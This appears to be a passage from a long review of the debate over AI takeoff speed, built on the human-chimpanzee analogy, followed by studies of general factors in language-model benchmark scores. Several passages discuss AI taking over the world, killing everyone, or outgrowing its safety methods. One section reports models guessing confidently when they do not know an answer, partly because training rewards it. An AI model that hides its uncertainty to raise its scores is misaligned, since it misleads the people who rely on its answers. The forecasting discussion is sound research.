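Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, rejects the second premise. In his view, the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Language made these insights more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide travel gave people more use for them. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of these traits, so humans could pull far ahead of other species without a large improvement in brain design.

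Hanson also argues from the history of innovation that most of the value comes from many small innovations, and that those useful across a wide range of tasks are rare and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he thinks a single insight is very unlikely to improve all of it greatly. He expects future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources. It would then be hard for one AI project to go from "tiny to taking over the world" within weeks.

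How far ahead one AI project could get also depends on whether its rivals can copy its progress fast enough to keep up. Countries that industrialized late gained a great deal by copying the leaders, but chimpanzees could copy hardly anything from humans. Yudkowsky agrees that hominins pulled ahead partly because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. An AI company is more like a country in this respect, since its rivals can hire its staff, read its papers and imitate its products.

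Hanson's emphasis on knowledge has held up better than his favourite example, Cyc, a project to build a large store of facts for an AI to reason with. Later systems did need a vast amount of human knowledge, but they learned it from text with a fairly simple method. This suggests that knowledge and a general learner can both be essential.

Apes raised in human homes are a bigger problem for Hanson. He explains their failure to take even simple jobs in human society by noting that people have domesticated very few species and that most animals refuse to take orders. That may explain why chimpanzees do poorly at jobs, but not why a chimpanzee that cooperates with people for years still learns so little from them. The inherited change that lets human culture accumulate may have been small, such as slightly more accurate copying, but in that case culture produced much of what the second premise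 attributes to the change itself.

Vinding also concludes from the importance of culture that the human leap cannot happen twice. Going from no symbolic language to science, or from no cumulative technology to an industrial economy, was a step from zero to one. Better theories and larger power stations only extend what we already have. He therefore rejects the idea that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees.

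Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013. He accepted that humans may have crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but asked how far past it we are. People explain things slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might transfer whole skills or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also gave the other side's best reply, that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than every later improvement. But if the first step captured most of the gain, it is hard to explain why growth was so rapid after printing, which came long after speech and writing.

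Vinding also argues that we can understand a great deal about any future intelligence, because it will have to obey physics and compete for limited resources. This is true, but knowing a system's limits isn't enough to predict what it will do within them. Even a chess grandmaster, who knows all the rules, can't predict how a strong program will win. An advantage can also be decisive even if it is only quantitative.

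The width of the human range of intelligence affects how abrupt an AI's rise would look. On a scale that puts chimpanzees at 60, an average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, AI would pass through the whole human range almost at once. Vinding tests this idea with chess ratings.

| Player | Approximate rating |
|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 |
| Novice | 800 |
| Expert | 2,000–2,199 |
| Magnus Carlsen's highest rating | 2,882 |
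| Estimate for the best possible program | 3,600 |

Chess computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, while their hardware became about a million times as powerful. So the range of human ability is wide on at least one task. But the gap above Carlsen is small partly because chess has a ceiling. Two perfect players may draw every game, and science has no obvious limit of this kind. Slow progress on one task also doesn't rule out fast progress on many tasks at once.

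### What evolution selected for

"Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential reply to the third premise. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. These abilities were enormously useful to humans as a group, but an individual gains little by passing knowledge on, and evolution can't select for benefits to distant descendants. We should therefore not be surprised if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at culture. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes earlier, and AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly.

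Christiano argues that the human leap was abrupt because culture began to matter for selection only late. Similarly, if a school that had never taught chess started to teach it, the pupils' chess would improve dramatically even though their ability to learn had not changed.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. It means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

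In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo divides this reply into two questions. Could simple changes make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will humans continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs? He gives a 50% probability of "yes" to the first and 30% to the second, and calls all of these arguments speculative.

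On the first question, Ngo considers three reasons why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. His probabilities are very rough.

| Possible main reason | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human general and social abilities | 40% |
| Selection does not directly favour the skills in such species | 45% |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social abilities | 15% |

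Only the second reason clearly supports Christiano. It is plausible because language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts them. But many animals have evolved to help one another despite similar obstacles, often by helping relatives first. If simple forms of culture would have been even more useful, it is odd that they didn't spread too. The other two reasons suggest that some skills become useful or attainable only when others are already in place. AI developers could then see the same jump, even if they aimed carefully for those skills.

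On the second question, Ngo doubts that developers will avoid long oversights of their own. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early ones in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted how much cultural learning could do for chimpanzees without having seen it.

An overlooked idea could cause a larger jump if computing power has grown by the time someone finds it. More computing power makes the idea less important if ideas and computing power can replace each other, but much more valuable if they multiply each other's effects. Ngo thought in 2020 that AI was moving towards the latter.

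Developers also can't select for usefulness directly. They train networks on tasks they can measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. Ngo argues that AI training could therefore go wrong in a similar way to evolution.

A commenter on Ngo's post objects that what developers select for matters more than how well they select. Even a clumsy developer who always kept the more useful system would get fairly steady gains in usefulness. This seems right over a series of models, because customers and developers notice which ones are useful even if the training task is only a proxy for usefulness. But it doesn't rule out a large jump from one model to the next.

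Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the two positions. Suppose someone bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Christiano would expect the monkeys to reach one much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a path about as uneven as ours.

### Learning that dies with the learner

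In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a different argument against the third premise. He is replying to the idea that AI will suddenly become capable in many domains while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. He thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and starts again. Culture let humans pass on part of what each generation had learned. Pope illustrates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years:

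$$2 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reached later generations, culture would preserve about 126,000 updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

That figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate. It depends on treating a brain update and a generation of natural selection as comparable units, although selection can act on thousands of variants at once. The study that compared changes in human tools with changes in fossil bones and teeth found a ratio of only about 50. It measured the size of physical changes, not information, so the two numbers don't contradict each other. Either would support Pope's more modest point that culture gave humans a much faster way to accumulate knowledge.

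AI developers concentrate their computing power on a few large models, rather than spending nearly all of it on learners that they then delete. Each leading model also uses much more computing power than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of what they had learned would add little. Pope concludes that AI has no untapped source of progress like the one that culture opened to humans.

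He also denies that human evolution shows that many abilities can emerge together without new information. In his account, people became capable in so many domains because culture kept widening what each generation could learn from. An AI system should likewise need new training data to become competent in a new domain.

Pope convincingly explains the speed of cultural change, but not why only one species gained so much from passing on knowledge. AI might have a counterpart to whatever inherited improvement made human culture so productive.

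AI also has a partial equivalent of learning that dies with the learner. A model can work out something new during a task, but this doesn't automatically change the model other users are running. If developers found a reliable way to combine what millions of copies learn during their tasks, progress might speed up. There would be less to gain than there was in human evolution, because new models already learn from people's writing and from the output of earlier models.

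Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen by other routes, with AIs helping design better AIs or collecting new data that make them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks researchers should study it through experiments on AI instead of inferring its course from evolution.

### Thresholds without a known location

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument in 2025 in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that smooth changes in a system can have sudden results. If 1,000 neutrons in a nuclear reactor produce 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they produce 1,001, it keeps growing.

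Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to our ancestors, whose brains became slightly larger and slightly better in many steps. Humans have no special module for engineering, and the main visible difference between our brains and those of chimpanzees is that ours are three or four times as large. They call the human brain a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. They give size more weight here than Yudkowsky did in 2013, though "slightly upgraded" still leaves room for better algorithms.

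The restated argument claims less than the original. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know which change mattered, and suggest it may have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture in which every part had to be good enough. They accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since language models had some knowledge of both from the start. The threshold might instead be better long-term memory or the ability to build better AIs.

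This version avoids many of the objections to a single cause, but it also predicts less. If the threshold could be almost anything, and researchers could be at any distance from it, a long period of smooth progress wouldn't be evidence against this version. The human case can show that gradual improvements sometimes have abrupt consequences, but it can't show that AI will reach such a threshold or make it more likely that the next model will cross it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a fast takeoff fairly likely, but their main argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on it, because they expect the same outcome if AI surpasses humans slowly.

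### One lineage and its observers

All of these arguments rely on a single leap. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects to this sample size of one and looks for other pairs of species that differ in intelligence. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards' future, and leopards sometimes kill them. So greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring dominance. Someone who thinks dominance requires a threshold level of intelligence could reply that chimpanzees fall below it, but humans would be their only evidence of where it lies.

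Counting more apes doesn't solve the problem, because chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas inherited much of their anatomy and behaviour from shared ancestors. They are therefore not three independent tests of whether a human-like mind evolves. Neanderthals aren't a separate case either, because they shared most of the human lineage's history.

Our existence is also a biased sample, since nobody observes the planets where intelligent life didn't evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this observer selection effect in 2012. According to Yudkowsky's summary, their main conclusion is that we can still learn something from the timing of evolutionary steps, though not from the fact that they happened.

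Suppose many people each have one hour to open two locks in turn. The first lock takes 100 hours on average and the second takes 10. Hardly anyone succeeds, but those who do spend about 20 minutes on each lock on average, with 20 minutes left over. They can't tell from their own times which lock was harder. But if someone opened the second lock in only a few seconds, it was probably easy.

The same reasoning applies to evolution. If intelligent life needed several very unlikely steps, we should expect them to be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, however much they differed in difficulty. With five such steps in 5 billion years, the chance that any particular one took less than 6 million years is about 0.6%, so the change from ape to human was probably not one of them. Even for the 50 million years or so that separate us from mouse-like ancestors, the chance is only about 5%.

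This counts against the idea that humans owe their minds to an extremely lucky combination of mutations. Once ape-like minds existed, the evolution of something like a human mind may not have been very unlikely. But we can't tell from the timing whether one change or hundreds were responsible. A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because natural selection doesn't favor useless intermediate forms, but people make wheels easily.

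Birds provide better evidence about the earlier part of the path. Ravens perform nearly as well as apes on several kinds of task, although they are only distantly related to us and their brains are organized differently. Humans would exist whether or not ravens were clever, so our own existence doesn't bias this evidence. It suggests that flexible, ape-like intelligence can evolve more than once and in differently organized brains. However, birds and mammals inherited neurons and a basic brain from the same ancestor, so comparing them doesn't show how hard those were to evolve.

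No bird lineage has developed science or anything like human cumulative culture. Birds are therefore an independent example of evolution reaching roughly ape-level intelligence, but not of it going from there to human-level intelligence, which is the step the argument about AI relies on.

### How much a forecast should change

A commenter on Ngo's post thought he had been too cautious. Christiano's reply seems to hold only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes. If the answers are independent, the probability of two yeses is 50% of 30%, or 15%, so the commenter suggested that Ngo should be about 85% confident that the reply fails. Ngo, who had changed his forecast only slightly, explained that his post was a reply to a reply to one piece of support for a larger argument, and that at each level he became less confident that the debate was about the right thing.

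An invented example shows how this works. Suppose you give a 50% probability to the view that a small, general change caused the human leap, and 50% to the matching view about AI. New evidence then raises the first probability to 75%. If the analogy is sound, the second should rise to 75% too. If the analogy is irrelevant, it should stay at 50%. With an even chance of each, the new probability for AI is

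$$0.5 \times 75\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 62.5\%$$

The limit applies in both directions.

| Probability of the view about humans | Resulting probability of the view about AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 75% |

Even complete certainty about human evolution would leave a one-in-four chance that the matching view about AI is wrong. Proof that the human leap had many specialized causes would lower the probability for AI only to 25%. Direct evidence, such as how broad AI abilities become as models grow, doesn't lose half its force in this way.

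The even chance is only an assumption and should depend on what researchers discover about humans. The analogy becomes more relevant to developers who build larger models if larger brains explain most of the leap, and less relevant if, as Pope argues, the leap depended mainly on saving knowledge that would otherwise have died with each generation.

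## How general AI systems have turned out to be

Researchers can now learn more about AI from AI systems than from apes. They can give the same tests to hundreds of language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, and look for the kind of general factor that psychologists find in people. They can also compare the models with people, one ability at a time. The two methods give very different impressions of how general the models are.

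### One factor in the benchmark scores

AI researchers test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) treated benchmark tasks as mental tests and language models as the people taking them. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension, and skill at predicting the next word) fitted their data better than one. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. But the sample was small and the statistical fit was poor.

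Larger samples pointed to a single factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public collection and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The correlations between their tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained only to predict text.

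More recent studies cover newer models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had taken all five of his main tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed a larger set of models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard that counts each effort setting of a model as a separate entry. Of its entries, 421 had enough scores to include, and 96 of those had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

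| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by one component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
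| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% by one component |

The percentages depend on the method and the choice of tests, so the differences between the single-factor studies mean little. But all of them are well above the roughly 40% typical in humans. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because models take tests with hundreds of questions and never get tired, so measurement error hides less of the correlation. Their tests were also more alike than those in a good set of human tests, and none measured spatial ability.

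The general factor is weaker across a wider range of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a general index. Its 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that the first component of these scores explained about half the variance. A second component was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

### Size, training data and release dates

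A general factor could appear even if models had no single underlying ability. A library that doubles its shelf space will probably have more books on both law and gardening, although neither subject helps with the other. A larger model can likewise learn more about many unrelated subjects. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised the general component by about the same amount within a family of models.

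Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate language models' ability from their size. One factor explained 72% of the variance shared across 19 kinds of problem. When he subtracted the score expected for a model's number of parameters, the average correlation between problems fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When he included size in a statistical model, the dominant factor split into two large ones. He attributes the split to how the statistical model handles size, but it was nearly identical when he left size out and only converted the scores to a different scale. The drop in correlations is therefore better evidence than the split that size matters.

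Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose the three species in the earlier example of G without g were models from three successive years. A model that beat its rivals from the same year on one test would be no more likely to beat them on the other, but the two scores would still correlate at 0.91 across all twelve models.

Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each test, which reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be zero. So release date doesn't explain the whole factor. Zhu also points out that the trend over time includes real progress, so subtracting the trend removes that progress too.

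What remains could still come from shared causes outside the models. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and try to do well on the same popular benchmarks. A company with more money can buy more computing power and better data for every subject.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor may have been declining as models specialize. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four later ones. But with four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance by chance, so we can conclude almost nothing from the later figure.

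### One ability or many paid improvements

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

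Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on the second component. They did well at agentic tasks, in which a system carries out a series of steps with software, but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the improvement apparently didn't carry over to mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

That weakness in mathematics did not last. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes an AI-written proof, released by Anthropic in November 2026, that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's models got better at mathematics because they improved in general or because the company worked on mathematics specifically.

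An experiment that trained a model in one domain and measured the effects in others would be more informative than correlations. Experiments were more informative with mice, whose general factor rose after working memory training. In slightly similar data from Burnell and colleagues, models with extra training in following instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor but lower on the factor for predicting text. This may not be a real trade-off between abilities, because such training deliberately moves a model's predictions away from ordinary text.

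Researchers can also test how much a single overall score leaves out. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. The extra factors improved the predictions only with some methods.

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted which of two newer systems would do better on a given benchmark 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In another test, the researchers predicted each system's score on a benchmark from two general factors. Adding a language model's estimate of that score reduced the squared error by 42%. General factors are therefore useful for ranking systems, but they miss differences that more specific knowledge can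 predict.

### How a strong factor can hide an uneven profile

A general factor describes only how models differ from one another, so it doesn't show how their abilities compare with ours. These invented scores illustrate this.

| | Advanced algebra | Obscure facts | Remembering last week's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 35 | 10 |
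| Model 3 | 90 | 50 | 15 |

The models' scores on the three tests correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is better than the human at algebra and far worse at remembering the conversation.

Real models also have uneven abilities, and research mathematics is one of their strengths. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them without anyone designing a separate program for each.

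Some leading models are much worse than others at recognising what they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, although Argon scored nine points lower than Carbon on the firm's overall index.

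This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not all its answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. The first will give about 18 wrong answers and the second about two. The first gives more correct answers, but the second may be safer to use when a wrong answer is worse than none. Guessing may also be partly a result of training, since it raises a model's score on any test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is unable to detect gaps in its knowledge.

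### Scoring AI against human abilities

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The year before, Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities on the basis of a century of mental testing. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth up to ten points.

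| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten scores rose in two years, so progress was broad. But GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and retain it. A system can partly make up for this by writing notes and rereading them. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of how uneven AI progress can be than of what today's best systems lack.

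*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strong abilities hide weak ones. A system with 5.7 points for every ability would have the same total as GPT-5 but a very different profile. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of averaging them, GPT-5's overall score would be zero because its memory score is zero. Neither method is clearly right, because a missing ability may ruin a system's performance at one job without affecting its performance at another.

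*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system has to act on its own initiative or can wait for a prompt. The ten-point maximum also hides superhuman ability. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved famous conjectures couldn't score higher.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI is moving up a single scale from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in different environments. But they think there is no single correct way to weight the possible goals and environments, so equally reasonable weightings could rank the same two systems differently.

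Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities in ways that we don't expect from people. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the objects in a picture, but we can't assume the same of an AI. They therefore warn against two common inferences. One absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. And a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in humans.

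Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses a lot of information only when abilities are weakly correlated. Among language models the correlations are strong, so one number can rank the models fairly well. We can't use that number to place a human in the ranking, because humans have a different pattern of strengths. Their objection to a single scale therefore holds for comparisons between people and AI, but less so for comparisons between language models.

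Their warning about isolated failures also has limits. If a system fails at many versions of the same task, we can reasonably conclude that it lacks that ability, even if it excels at other things. Finding out what caused the failures is difficult, as it is in research on animals.

### Testing AI as if it were an animal

Comparative psychologists distinguish competence, what an individual can do, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Chimpanzees seemed unable to take another's perspective until experimenters let them compete for food. An AI system may likewise fail because of unclear instructions or a setting that gives it too little time to reason. To separate a lack of ability from a bad test, researchers can vary the instructions and format while keeping the underlying problem the same.

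A good score can also mislead, as it probably did with the mouse lemurs that seemed to understand human intentions. A language model can succeed by remembering an answer from its training data. Kearns cites studies in which scores changed drastically when researchers reworded questions or used different names in arithmetic problems, which should make no difference to someone who understands the arithmetic. Proofs of open conjectures are better evidence because nobody had published an answer for the model to memorize, but they don't show that it can reason equally well about everything else.

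Another source of error is treating human behaviour as the standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing other minds with an exaggerated picture of our own. For example, people may dismiss an AI's answer as mere pattern matching without asking how often humans do the same. A fair comparison would give people the same problems under similar conditions and count their mistakes too.

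Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a case in which human perception was a poor guide. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition program gives it a completely different label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that such programs don't understand what they classify. The mistakes still matter to anyone who relies on the program.

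*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a virtual world for testing AI on tasks based on animal experiments. Its designers wanted to know whether an AI that is superhuman at one game can cope with unfamiliar problems. They held a competition with ten categories of test, and the entrants did not know in advance which problems their systems would face. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best systems did significantly worse than a child on everything except getting food, internal modelling and judging quantities.

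*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a later version of the environment as a virtual laboratory for research on both animals and AI. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) used the environment to test language models, which solved some problems on the two easiest levels but did badly on most of the harder ones. Fifty-nine children clearly did better overall, and the language models did not beat the ten best systems from the original competition at any level.

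Those ten systems had practised in the virtual world, so their lead over the language models may reflect experience. The children had not practised there, but they had spent years moving among real objects. The language models also had to interpret the scene and control a body, and could have failed at either even if they understood how objects behave. The results are two years old. They show that the language models of 2024 had a large gap between verbal and physical skills, but that gap may have narrowed since.

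### Which predictions have held up

Cannell and Branwen expected larger general learners to gain many abilities without a separate design for each, and that expectation has held up well. According to Epoch AI, training early language models on ordinary web text was enough to beat specialized programs at many language tasks. But developers now also collect specialized training material for particular industries, so some of the breadth of recent models may come from many separate improvements, even though one network contains them all.

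General AI systems are evidence against the strongest version of the specialized account, which holds that an intelligent system needs a dedicated mechanism for each kind of problem. Developers did not have to build separate modules for grammar, algebra and programming. A trained network could still have developed specialized parts, so its success doesn't show that everything inside it is domain-general. Its success also doesn't show how human minds evolved, since our ancestors didn't have the text that these networks learn from.

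Goldfeder and colleagues expected separate AIs to have an advantage because each could use all its energy on a few tasks. General models now do well on so many tasks that separate systems are often unnecessary, though separate systems may still be cheaper or better for some jobs. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model can be very capable in its domain and still score low on the general index.

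Moravec's paradox, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, has been a better guide. Language models became good at advanced mathematics while still struggling with simple physical problems that children can solve. This fits the view that evolution gave humans sophisticated abilities for dealing with the physical world. But the internet also has far more text about algebra than data on how it feels to move a body, so the gap may be due more to training material than to how hard each ability was to evolve.

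General progress has also been fairly smooth, at least among released models. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026 through eight new records, the largest a gain of 3.2 points. This is closer to what Christiano and Pope expected than to one sudden jump. But the index can't measure models that companies haven't released, and steady gains in a score can have abrupt effects. AI solved few open mathematical problems until models became good enough, and then OpenAI posted hundreds of results in one day.

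Yudkowsky and Soares expected effects of this kind, but they specified the thresholds so loosely that the sudden run of mathematical results only weakly supports their argument. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory has a similar problem when applied to AI, because nobody knows how to convert a brain's information capacity into a number of parameters. Byrnes's forecast is about a different kind of AI, so language models can't confirm or refute it. The prediction that AI would have uneven abilities was correct, but it was a very safe prediction unless it named the weak abilities in advance.

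A sharper test would be to see whether models with more general capability do better at an unusual task that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI proposes something like this, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure a task is new to a model. Developers could run the test properly if they wrote down, before training a model, which untrained abilities they expected to improve and by how much.
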